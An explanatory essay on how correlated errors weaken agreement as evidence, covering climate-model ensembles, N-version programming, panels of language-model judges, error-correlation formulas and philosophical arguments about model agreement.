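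All four single-model ensembles failed to match observations of sea-level pressure and of the sunlight the Earth absorbs under clear skies. Over much of the globe, the observed values lay outside the range spanned by each ensemble's members. The Japanese and American ensembles, whose estimates of climate sensitivity do not overlap, also failed to match the observed effect of clouds on sunlight. That effect largely explains why the Japanese estimates are so high and the American ones so low. The failures to match the present climate may therefore matter for the projections too, although Yokohata and colleagues warn that the link is not straightforward.

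The researchers could not tell whether the narrowness is a basic feature of single-model ensembles or a result of how the teams chose the parameter values. The teams had designed these ensembles to study climate sensitivity, so they mostly varied parameters related to clouds. Sea-level pressure and clear-sky sunlight depend more on how air moves and where it carries water vapour, and the ensembles may have been too narrow because nobody varied the relevant parameters. The British teams also varied about twice as many parameters as the others.

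Most of the same researchers repeated the comparison in 2013 with 28 models from the fifth phase of CMIP and some new single-model ensembles. In one of these ensembles, the developers went beyond changing parameter values. They switched each of three blocks of code, for convection, cloud physics and vertical mixing, between an older and a newer version of the Japanese model, which gave eight combinations.

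The multi-model ensembles passed again, with slightly domed histograms, and the perturbed-parameter ensembles were again too narrow, though one only barely. The ensemble with switched code also passed, but it had only eight members, which makes the test less sensitive. When the researchers measured distances, these members were often closer to one another than to reality. Switching some of the code seems to widen an ensemble usefully, but not to make it as varied as a set of separately built models.

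Passing the test means less for climate models than for weather forecasts. Neighbouring points on the map tend to have similar errors, so the whole globe provides only about ten independent cases, which would reveal only a gross failure. Yokohata and colleagues compare this with a set of weather forecasts that covered about 17 independent dates and 25 independent regions.

The model builders had also seen much of the data. Tuning models to observations pulls the ensemble towards those observations, which might explain the domed shape. When researchers tested the CMIP3 models on the coldest part of the last ice age, a climate far from the one the models had been tuned to, they found no sign that the spread was too wide.

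An ensemble can also pass the test when its members share errors. The CMIP3 models and the HadCM3 ensemble both passed on the warming trend. Yet the maps of where reality fell within their ranges looked very similar, and both ensembles warmed the Pacific and South America too much. Yokohata and colleagues concluded that this must be a common bias in the models of the time. The histogram did not reveal the bias because it pools the whole globe, so places where the models warm too much can offset places where they warm too little. The problem has lasted, at least in the tropics, where every model in more recent tests simulated the pattern of sea-surface temperature poorly.

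### Why separately built models are related

Climate models resemble each other partly because of their shared history. Pirtle and colleagues recount that the first working models of the global atmosphere appeared in the mid-1950s, all based on the same simplified equations. By the 1960s, four groups were trying to build realistic models. Some later groups wrote their own models, but many started from a version of another group's, and former students of the original groups founded other groups. By the mid-1980s, writing a model from scratch took so much time and money that almost nobody did it.

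The results were visible in the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The report drew on 23 models. Two of them, from Britain's Hadley Centre, were an older and a newer version of the same model. Two Canadian entries were one model at different resolutions, and two American ones seem to have differed mainly in their numerical methods. The models also shared gaps. For example, almost all included sulfate aerosol, but very few included aerosol from cities.

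Models can also grow alike because their builders try to match the same observations. Pirtle and colleagues quote the climate scientists Claudia Tebaldi and Reto Knutti, who observe that once a team is satisfied with a model, it rarely checks whether other parameter values would fit the observations equally well but give a different projection. Knutti and colleagues are also concerned that scientists use the same datasets to develop, evaluate and rank models. This process removes disagreement about the past, but it may leave errors in the projections and can make them harder to see.

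The membership of these ensembles is also partly accidental. Each centre with the interest and the money contributes a model, usually its best one, so the ensemble is a collection of best guesses. Nobody has tried to sample the full range of plausible models. Knutti and colleagues give an example of how this can distort the spread. In the CMIP3 projections for 2100, the range of warming looked wider for two lower-emission scenarios than for a high-emission one, although uncertainty should grow with the amount of warming. This happened because fewer models had run the high-emission scenario. Among the models that had run all three, the range for the lower scenarios was much narrower.

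Researchers often narrow the ensemble further by choosing the models that best match past observations. Pirtle and colleagues describe a study of the South Asian monsoon that kept six of 22 models on this basis, and all six projected more rain. A study of Arctic sea ice also ended up with six models, only one of which was in the monsoon group. The six monsoon models may share something that makes them good at simulating monsoons, in which case their agreement about future monsoons is weaker evidence than six independent results would be.

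Whether two models count as relatives depends on what we take a model to be. *Multi-model ensembles in climate science* (Jebeile and Crucifix, 2020) describes two views. A model can be seen as a combination of interchangeable modules, or as the product of many expert judgements that its team has made over the years. The difference matters for a recent case reported in *AI and climate modeling update* (Gavin, 2026), a post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, in which AI agents translated a complete ocean model into a different programming language. The two programs would have little in common line by line, but they embody the same scientific judgements. Adding the translation to an ensemble would increase the number of members without adding any new judgements.

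The AI models of the atmosphere compared in a project called AIMIP cannot yet provide an independent check on projections of global warming, because none of them responds realistically to carbon dioxide. They were trained on ERA5, a widely used reconstruction of past weather. In the early results Gavin describes, they did well at the short-term forecasts they were designed for. When the testers raised the temperature of the oceans uniformly, the models' responses were mostly unreliable, but they varied widely enough to make the problem visible.

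### How many distinct models there are

Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, tried to measure how much separate information 24 CMIP3 models contain. They compared each model with observations from 1979 to 1999 and mapped its errors in 35 quantities for each season. They estimated an effective number of models from how similar these error maps were. The number would be 1 if all the models made identical errors, and 24 if their errors were unrelated.

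The models' error maps were similar. For rainfall, each model's map correlated with the average error map of all 24 models at between 0.52 and 0.81. Pennell and Reichler removed this common pattern from every map and measured the remaining resemblance. Even then, two methods gave only about 9 and 7.5 effective models over the northern hemisphere, and the figure ranged from about 3 to about 15 depending on the quantity. With the common pattern left in, one of the methods gave a figure between 3 and 4.

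The lower figure is more relevant to whether unanimity can be trusted. The pattern that all the models share is a common-mode error, and if we remove it before counting, the result measures only how much the models vary apart from that error.

The nine most similar pairs of models came from the same centre or shared code. But Pennell and Reichler found similarities across all the models, so dropping the obvious duplicates would not make the rest independent. They estimated that one more model of the same kind would add about 1 to 1.5% more information, compared with 4.2% if the models were independent. Similarly, when Knutti and colleagues averaged models' temperature maps, the error fell considerably up to about five models and hardly at all after ten. Averaging reduced the largest errors least.

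One limit of these counts is that models can resemble one another because they are all correct, which is no cause for concern. Pennell and Reichler mostly avoid this problem by comparing errors instead of results, but a mistake in the observations would then look like an error shared by every model. The counts also describe the present climate, and Knutti and colleagues point out that nobody knows how the similarities carry over to the future, since there are no future observations to compare with.

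The problem seems to have grown since then. *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity* (Kuma, 2022) reports that modelling centres commonly share code, which makes their results statistically dependent. The dependence was stronger in the sixth phase of CMIP (CMIP6) than in the fifth, partly because more of the runs came from the same models. Large families of related models added weight to the high estimates of climate sensitivity in CMIP6, and correcting for their over-representation lowers the median by 0.43 degrees.

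### Dry regions that did not become more humid

Water vapour over dry land is a clear recent example of a mistake that climate models share. Air can hold about 7% more vapour for each degree of warming. Averaged over the globe and the full depth of the atmosphere, vapour has increased at about this rate, both in models and in observations. *Observed humidity trends in dry regions contradict climate models* (Simpson, McKinnon and colleagues, 2024) examines the air near the ground in arid and semi-arid regions from 1980 to 2020. Vapour there also increased by close to 7% per degree in the models, but it hardly changed in the observations.

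In the American Southwest, vapour pressure, the part of the air's pressure that comes from water vapour, fell by 0.58 to 0.81 hectopascals over the period, depending on the dataset. In the middle 90% of the CMIP6 simulations, it rose by 0.14 to 1.04 hectopascals. The largest drop in any simulation was 0.19 hectopascals.

The simulations therefore differed a good deal and still missed the real trend. Simpson and colleagues also found that trends in a large ensemble of runs from a single model varied almost as much as those in the whole CMIP6 collection. They infer that most of the variation between simulations came from chance fluctuations in the climate. The wide spread was thus not a sign that the ensemble covered the scientific uncertainty.

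The researchers checked several other explanations. Rainfall in the Southwest had declined, and less rain usually means less vapour, but the observed drop was still far outside the range of the models after they allowed for this. Giving the models the real sea-surface temperatures did not remove the mismatch either. The mismatch also extended beyond the Southwest. In dry areas around the world where rainfall had barely changed, vapour had fallen over about 52% of the area, compared with about 10% in the CMIP6 simulation with the most widespread decline.

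Faulty measurements could in principle produce such a gap, and the ERA5 reconstruction does overstate how much relative humidity has fallen over land. But the smallest observed drop in the Southwest comes from carefully corrected station records and is still about three times the largest simulated drop. As Simpson and colleagues argue, measurement errors would also have to explain why the mismatch is global, develops steadily, and appears mainly in dry climates. In wetter regions, they found the mismatch only in the driest months.

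One of their findings shows how such an error can escape notice. Wildfire risk depends on the vapour pressure deficit, the gap between how much vapour the air could hold and how much it contains. The observed trend in the deficit in the Southwest was within the range of the models. But the models tended to warm the region too much, which increased the deficit and made up for the drying they failed to produce. Someone who checked only the deficit would have concluded that the models were doing well.

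Simpson and colleagues list five possible causes:

- The land in the models may always have too much water available.
- Real land may have dried out more in response to warming than it does in the models.
- Plants may respond to extra carbon dioxide differently than the models assume.
- The models may get runoff wrong.
- They may get the transport of moisture through the air wrong.

The researchers favour explanations that involve water from the land, because the mismatch appears in dry regions worldwide even though these regions have different moisture sources and wind systems.

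Later work mostly agrees. In *Deciphering the role of evapotranspiration in declining relative humidity trends over land*, Kim and Johnson (2025) identified differences in the trend of evapotranspiration (the water that reaches the air from soil and plants) as a prominent cause of the models' error in relative humidity. They suggest that current models may overestimate how much evapotranspiration has intensified.

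*Do Models Mis-Represent Evaporative Regimes in Arid and Semi-Arid Regions?*, a research abstract from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, proposes a mechanism. Evaporation from wet soil depends mostly on how much sunlight is available, but evaporation from dry soil depends on how much water is left. If models treat dry land too much like wet land, simulated evaporation will continue after real evaporation has slowed.

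According to the abstract, the mismatch also persists in a simulation of the United States with a 4-kilometre grid and boundary conditions from ERA5. That makes coarse resolution or misplaced large-scale winds less likely to be the main cause, and fits the suspicion that models represent the land incorrectly. Land-surface models are also known to keep shallow soil in dry regions too wet.

But the question is still open. Simpson and colleagues cite studies of droughts in which more water was available for evaporation in reality than in the models, the opposite of what their first explanation would predict. *A theoretical index for understanding distinct land relative humidity trends* (2026) attributes the poor understanding of these trends to limited observations and the lack of a theory. It proposes a theory based on the ratio of rainfall to the amount of water that could evaporate if the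 supply were unlimited.

If the climate models behind the aerosol planner's training data give dry land too much water, all fifty of the planner's rollouts could underestimate how dry the air over farmland there would become.

### What the models got right together

Climate models have also been right together, most importantly about global warming. The IPCC wrote in 2007, in a sentence that Pirtle and colleagues quote, that models unanimously predicted substantial warming as greenhouse gases increase, and that the size of this warming was consistent with independent estimates from observed changes and from reconstructions of past climates. The IPCC thus treated unanimity as one of several reasons for confidence, and the others did not depend on the models having been built independently.

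Yokohata and colleagues found that, at finer scales too, the multi-model ensembles they tested and most of the single-model ones gave a broadly reliable picture of how temperature and rainfall vary around the world.

Shared assumptions can help explain both the successes and the failures. All the models include the conservation of energy and the effect of greenhouse gases on heat leaving the Earth. Physicists have tested these principles in many other ways, so it does no harm that every model relies on them. But the models estimate how much water leaves dry soil using approximate rules that scientists have had much less opportunity to test. So when models agree, it helps to know which shared assumptions the result depends on.

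In dry regions, the CMIP6 models matched the observed rise in temperature over 41 years fairly well, but for the same land and years they predicted an increase in water vapour that did not occur. The model builders already knew about most of the warming, so the temperature match was not a pure forecast. But they also had most of the humidity measurements, and the models still got that trend wrong.

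## Independence: how many separate opinions an ensemble holds

Climate centres build their models separately, but the models' errors are so alike that 24 of them may be equivalent to fewer than ten independent ones. A planner needs the same kind of count to judge how far to trust fifty simulations that agree. That count depends on how independent the simulations are, and people use "independent" to mean three different things.

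Members can come from different builders, such as two companies or universities. They can use different methods, such as different equations, algorithms or programming languages. Or their errors can be statistically independent, meaning that learning one member is wrong about a question does not change the probability that another is wrong too.

Two judges who are each wrong 10% of the time will both be wrong 1% of the time only if their errors are statistically independent. Using separate builders or methods may make errors less related, but there is no guarantee that it will. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how closely the errors of nine language models were correlated. The correlation was 0.60 between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 0.44 between two models from OpenAI.

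### The effective number of members

Suppose an ensemble has *k* members, each member's error has standard deviation *s*, and the errors of any two members have correlation ρ. The variance of the average's error combines *k* variances of s² and k(k − 1) covariances of ρs², all divided by k². This simplifies to

s² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

With *n* independent members, the variance would be s²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for *n* gives the effective number of members:

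effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The *k* members count as *k* separate opinions if their correlation ρ is 0, and as one if ρ is 1. Fifty members correlated at 0.9 count as 50/45.1, or about 1.1. Adding members soon stops helping because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.11 at a correlation of 0.9 and 2.5 at 0.4.

Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, applies the formula to panels of evaluators whose lasting biases are correlated but whose moment-to-moment noise is not. Twelve evaluators with biases correlated at 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent ones would. Averaging their scores still reduces the noise to 0.29 of a single evaluator's, so the panel's scores are much steadier than one evaluator's but almost as biased.

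The language models that made Fermi estimates had errors correlated at 0.91 within a model and 0.59 between models. At those correlations, fifty answers from one model count as 1.1 independent answers, and answers from fifty different models would count as about 1.7.

The aerosol planner's rollouts are no more independent. If the error they share varies from plan to plan with a typical size of 0.6 degrees, and each rollout's own error is typically 0.1 degrees, then the shared error accounts for 0.36/0.37 of the variance. The correlation between rollouts equals that fraction, about 0.97, so fifty rollouts count as 1.03 independent ones.

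The formula assumes that all pairs are equally correlated, although this often matters little. Kohli's nine models counted as 2.18 by the formula and 2.16 by a method that does not need the assumption. A more serious problem is that correlation only measures how errors vary from question to question. If every member is too warm by the same amount every time, the correlation is unaffected, and the effective number can look high while all the members are wrong. Because ρ is a correlation between errors, measuring it also requires questions with known answers.

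### How often two judges are wrong together

Averages matter for quantities such as degrees of cooling, but a planner often needs a verdict, such as whether a plan is safe. Suppose two judges have error rates p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub>, and their errors have correlation ρ. The probability that both are wrong about the same question is

p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub> + ρ√(p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>)p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>))

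Two judges with error rates p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are both wrong with probability p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub> plus the covariance of their errors. The product is how often both would be wrong if their errors were unrelated, and the covariance adds the overlap due to correlation. If the question has only two possible answers, two wrong judges must give the same answer, so this probability is also the rate of false agreement. With more possible answers, they can be wrong in different ways, so false agreement may be rarer.

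For two judges who are each wrong about 10% of yes-or-no questions, the formula gives these results:

| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | Both right | Agreed verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 81% | 1.2% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 84.6% | 5.2% |
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 10% |

As the correlation rises, the judges agree more often and their agreement becomes less reliable. At a correlation of 1 they always agree, so a second judge adds no information.

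Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula to study language models that check one another. They point out that error rates alone don't determine how often two judges are wrong together. If one judge is wrong 10% of the time and the other 5%, both would be wrong on 0.5% of questions if their errors were unrelated, but they could both be wrong on as many as 5%. So someone who knows both error rates may still misjudge the risk of false agreement by a factor of ten.

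### Programs that failed together

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write several versions of a program from one specification. All the versions run on each input, and the system uses the majority's output. The Airbus A310 similarly used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. Some engineers also proposed testing programs in pairs and treating any output the two programs agreed on as correct. The predicted gains in reliability depended on the versions failing independently.

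In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested that assumption. They asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine to write a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project. Each of the 27 programs had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million further tests and compared every output with that of a thoroughly tested reference program.

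Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst gave correct results on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently at the same rates. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Programs from both universities shared faults, so having separate builders had not prevented them. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles themselves, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at the program's limited precision. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, covered only one of the two ways the points could be arranged. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times. Whenever the second failed, the first failed too, so comparing them would never have exposed the second program's mistake.

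Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of the method, and several of his former students disputed the result. They argued that the experiment used a casual process and "classroom programmers", that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own study of six programs, in which only one pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

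In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their critics had counted identical faults when they should have counted coincident failures. Programs with different faults can still fail on the same input, as many of the programs in their experiment did. They also objected that the UCLA specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed algorithms in detail, which left the programmers less room to differ. They argued that the UCLA study had never tested whether failures were independent. A NASA study of twenty programs did test this and also rejected independence, even though it used a development method close to UCLA's and had one of the critics on its team.

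The evidence favours Knight and Leveson on the narrow question of whether failures are independent. Their critics may have been right that a stricter process produces fewer shared faults, but they had not shown that it makes failures independent. Knight and Leveson had tested one small program, written mostly by people with little professional experience, and they concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it never works.

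Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing cannot establish whether failures are independent in systems that must almost never fail. American regulators, for example, want critical aircraft systems to fail no more than about once in a billion hours. A single system with that failure rate would run for more than 100,000 years, on average, before failing, and researchers would need to see many failures to learn whether they coincide.

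*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the original experiment forty years later with AI agents in place of students. Each of 23 language models wrote a program to the original specification in each of three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 tests. In the million tests that followed, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

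Voting among these programs still helped a great deal, but far less than it would have if their failures had been independent. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a majority vote of three failed 131 times. With independent failures, the average group of three would have failed less than once.

### How separate work produces related errors

Two programmers who never communicate can still make related errors because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of inputs are easy and each program fails on 1% of them. The other 10% are hard, and each program fails on half of those. Suppose also that the programs fail independently within each group.

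Each program then fails on 5.9% of all inputs. They fail together on 2.5%, compared with about 0.35% if failures were independent overall, because most of their failures are on the same hard inputs. The correlation is 0.39, even though neither program's author copied from the other.

Difficulty in this sense can have many sources. Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the task had given them the most trouble, and the answers were very similar. Knight and Leveson thought the specification was not to blame. Ron and colleagues gave the same specification to AI agents and traced many of the shared failures to parts of it that were especially hard or ambiguous. A planner's models could share difficulties because the same physical process is hard for all of them to simulate, or because they all receive the same unclear description of the goal.

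Programs can look different without failing independently. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve language models solve 224 programming problems in five languages. Different models wrote more distinct programs than a single model did, but these programs still failed on the same tests far more often than they would by chance. When the researchers inspected the code by hand, they found that even different patterns of failure often had the same cause.

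Combining five programs by majority vote raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%. That was 44% of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently, and the figure dropped below 30% when all the programs came from one model. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt.

### Nine judges worth two votes

Developers now often use several language models to judge other models' answers, hoping that the majority will outvote any one judge's mistakes. Kohli tested a panel of nine such judges from seven developers. For each of 1,000 items, the judges read two short texts and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. Kohli treated the most common answer among 100 human annotators as correct.

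The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the effective number of independent judges was 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94% by majority vote.

All nine judges were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51 (5.1%). Each item had two wrong answers, so the judges could all be wrong and still disagree. They split between the two wrong answers on 22 of the 51 items and agreed on the same wrong answer on the other 29, or 2.9% of all items. The judges were therefore unanimous on 319 items, and 9.1% of those unanimous verdicts were wrong. If the judges had been independent, about 0.02% of unanimous verdicts would have been wrong.

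Unanimity was still informative. The majority was right on 90.9% of the items where all the judges agreed, but only 63.1% of the others. But it would be a mistake to treat the nine votes as nine separate pieces of evidence.

Some of the judges' apparent errors are open to question, since the human annotators often disagreed about these items too. Of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 were in the third of the sample where the annotators disagreed most. But ambiguity can't fully explain why the judges erred together. On the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the effective number rose only to 2.67. In a separate test, the same judges chose the better of two responses to questions with more definite answers. They were right 92.7% of the time, and their effective number was 1.99.

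Kohli also tried several ways to make the judges more independent. Rewording the instructions, reversing the order of the options and adding randomness to the answers made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the effective number to 1.94, and keeping only the best judge from each developer lowered it to 1.93. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges didn't solve the problem either.

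*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a somewhat better result for another panel, whose ten judges counted as 3.51 independent judges. It also compares two judges that differed only in their training seed. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, while the average for different models was 0.24. If the errors of all the networks in an ensemble of different seeds had a correlation of 0.36, the ensemble's effective number could never exceed 2.8, however many networks it contained. Changing the seed gives some independence, but far less than one separate opinion per network.

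### Better models, more similar mistakes

Two large comparisons found that more accurate language models make more similar mistakes, so the problem may not fade as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

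When two models on the smaller leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the larger leaderboard, where most questions had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random picking understates how often even unrelated test-takers would agree, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But it makes little difference to a planner whether models share an error because they learned it from the same text or because the wrong answer is plausible.

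Models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more errors. The more accurate two models were, the more often their errors matched, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and design. Companies do not always disclose how their models are related, which makes it harder to choose independent ones. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

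Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that corrects for accuracy. The correction is needed because good models agree often just by being right. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions. The measure is

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

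Observed agreement is the chance that the two models pick the same option, given the probability each assigns to every option. Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracy would agree if they spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. A similarity of 0 means the models agree no more than their accuracy explains, and 1 is the maximum.

Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Models in the more accurate groups were more similar to each other. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty did not seem to explain the trend. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and the researchers doubt that changing the network design alone would remove it. They have not established the cause, and both comparisons used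 multiple-choice questions and models that newer ones have since surpassed.

False agreement can become rarer even as models' errors become more similar, because better models also make fewer errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two older judges are each wrong 30% of the time with a correlation of 0.3, and two newer ones are each wrong 10% of the time with a correlation of 0.6. The older judges are both wrong on 15.3% of questions, and the newer ones on 6.4%. But the newer judges are less useful as checks on each other, because when one is wrong, the other is right only 36% of the time, compared with about half the time for the older judges.

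### When accuracy matters more than diversity

Gorbett and colleagues measured this trade-off by asking fifteen models from five families to judge true and false claims from five datasets. They examined 498 combinations of a dataset and a pair of models. They took each model's verdict both from its text answer and from a probe, a simple classifier trained to tell true claims from false ones using the model's internal activity. Here false agreement means that both models in a pair accept a false claim.

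With one type of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The rate of false agreement for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so whether two models came from different families was a poor guide to how often both would accept a false claim.

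The formula for two judges helps explain why. Suppose each judge accepts 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. False agreement is then

0.04 + 0.36 × 0.16 ≈ 9.8%

Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering each error rate from 20% to 17% reduces it to 8.0%. A modest gain in accuracy helps about as much as a substantial gain in diversity, because greater accuracy reduces both terms of the formula. The benefit of a more diverse partner can disappear if that partner is also a little less accurate.

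The same thing happened when the researchers compared probes with text answers. After they adjusted the two methods to accept equal shares of claims, false agreement was 13.3% for text and 9.1% for probes. Nearly all of the improvement came from fewer individual errors, and the probes' errors were at least as closely correlated as those of the text answers.

Majority votes show a similar pattern. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best jury of three small language models was right 89.61% of the time, and the best single judge 89.55%. When Kohli gave the panel of nine judges a second set of 1,000 items of the same kind, the majority vote was right on 77.7% and the best judge alone on 84.2%. However, finding out which judge is best requires questions with known answers.

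Diversity matters more when judges are very accurate. If two judges are each wrong 1% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.4, they are both wrong on about 0.41% of questions, and nearly all of that comes from the correlation. Halving the correlation reduces it to 0.21%, and halving both error rates reduces it to 0.20%. A planner that relies on highly accurate models to rule out a rare disaster has as much reason to reduce the correlation between their errors as to reduce the error rates. The correlation will also be harder to measure, as Butler and Finelli's argument about aircraft software implies.

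The value of diversity also depends on how the ensemble is used. Adding even a poor weather model can improve the probabilities from an overconfident ensemble, but a majority vote discards the spread and keeps only the winning answer.

### A check that needs no known answers

All of these measurements require correct answers, which a planner facing a new kind of action does not have. Gorbett and colleagues devised a check that finds some shared errors without correct answers. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", so that exactly one is true. A model that accepts both claims has made an error, whichever one is true. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error.

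The share of pairs on which both models accept both the true claim and the false one is a lower bound on the rate of false agreement. Suppose that two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of the ten, both models also accept the true claim, so the check detects the error. In the other four, at least one model rejects the true claim, so its answers are consistent and the check misses the error.

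The most troublesome case is when both models reverse the truth in this way, because their answers look exactly like those of two models that are both right. No further analysis of the same answers can tell the cases apart, since swapping which claim is true would make both models right without changing any answer. The check can therefore show that two models share errors, but it can't rule them out.

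How much false agreement the check finds depends on how the models fail. On the four datasets with suitable pairs, it found 71 to 98% of the false agreement in text answers, partly because the models tended to answer yes to everything. After the researchers corrected for this tendency, it found 30 to 78%. For probes on three of the datasets, it found only 5 to 39%. The researchers had trained the probes on both claims of each pair, which encouraged consistent answers, so more of the remaining errors were consistent too. Errors can therefore be harder to detect in models that are better at avoiding contradictions.

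The climate models that predicted more water vapour over dry land would have passed this check. Nearly all of them would have produced a yes for whether vapour there would rise and a no for whether it would fall, which is consistent but wrong. The aerosol planner's rollouts would also pass, because the monsoon cannot both arrive and fail in a single simulated future.

Gorbett and colleagues also tried to detect the remaining errors. They trained a detector on known cases of false agreement and measured how often it ranked a false agreement as more suspicious than a correct one, where guessing would score 0.5. With one type of probe, the detector scored 0.82 on the kind of data it was trained on, but only about 0.64 on unfamiliar datasets, and in some cases worse than guessing. Reading both models' internal activity together gave no advantage over reading the better one alone. The best results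 came from a more accurate probe that judged whether each claim was true.

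## Agreement as evidence: the argument premise by premise

Shared errors make agreement weaker evidence, but they do not necessarily make it worthless. People who trust an ensemble because its members agree are relying on an argument like this:

1. The models agree on a claim, for example that a plan is safe.
2. They would be unlikely to agree on it unless it were true.
3. So the claim is probably true.

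Anyone can check the first premise by looking at the models' results. The second is harder to check because it concerns what the models would have predicted if the claim were false. The conclusion also depends on how likely the claim was before anyone ran the models. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, combines the two:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × P(agreement if the claim is true) / P(agreement if it is false)

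Odds of 3 to 1 correspond to a probability of 75%. The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Agreement supports the claim if this ratio is above 1, makes no difference if it is 1, and counts against the claim if it is below 1.

*Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026), a paper on legal proof, describes a case in which the second premise is strong. An eyewitness tells a story that would clear the defendant but is so unusual that the court suspects a lie. Then a second, independent eyewitness tells a similar story. Two liars working separately would be very unlikely to invent the same unusual story, so each testimony makes the other more credible.

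The witnesses' agreement would mean much less if they had talked beforehand, or if any liar might have told the same story. The aerosol planner's fifty rollouts have both weaknesses, because one world model produced them all and "safe" is one of only two possible verdicts.

### Three routes from agreement

In *When Climate Models Agree*, the philosopher Wendy Parker (2011) examined what scientists can infer when climate models agree on an "interesting" hypothesis about the future, meaning one that scientists want to investigate and do not already consider very likely to be true or false. She considered whether agreement might show that the hypothesis is true, justify more confidence in it, or make the evidence for it more secure.

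If at least one model is right about a claim, and all the models agree on it, then they are all right. Scientists therefore need a reason to think that at least one model in the ensemble is right. They might have one if they had sampled the whole range of plausible models, or if past ensembles had nearly always included a correct model. But climate ensembles consist of whatever models the modelling centres contribute, and nobody knows where the range of plausible models ends. The models' track record also covers the past climate, which their builders partly tuned them to match.

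For agreement to increase confidence in a claim, it only has to be more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Parker examined three arguments that agreement meets this condition, one from Bayes' rule, one from a theorem about juries, and one that treats the models as a random sample. She found that none of them works for today's climate models, which leave out some of the same processes and simplify others in the same way. Even if each model is better than chance, the models may be more likely to agree on a falsehood than on a truth.

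Two models' joint endorsement of a claim can lower confidence in it, even when each model's endorsement alone would raise it. In an invented example, each model gives the right answer 60% of the time, whether or not the claim is true. When the claim is true, the models never make a mistake together, so both endorse it only 20% of the time. When it is false, they always make their mistakes together, so both endorse it 40% of the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.5 for their joint endorsement, compared with 1.5 for either endorsement alone.

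The third route, which Parker takes from the philosopher Kent Staley, concerns how strong the evidence would remain if someone found a mistake. If one model's result depends on a rule for clouds that turns out to be wrong, a second model that doesn't use the rule may still support the claim. The second model can help in this way only if its assumptions could all be true when one of the first model's is false, and climate models share many assumptions. Each result must also count as evidence, and Parker thinks it is largely unknown whether results about long-term climate change do.

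Parker called her findings disappointing, but they concern only what agreement alone can support. She does not question the expectation of further warming, which also rests on basic physics, observations and simpler models.

### Evidence without independence

In *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*, Dethier accepts that agreement rarely settles the questions climate scientists are working on. But Dethier rejects the usual explanation that the models are not independent enough, arguing that strict independence was never required.

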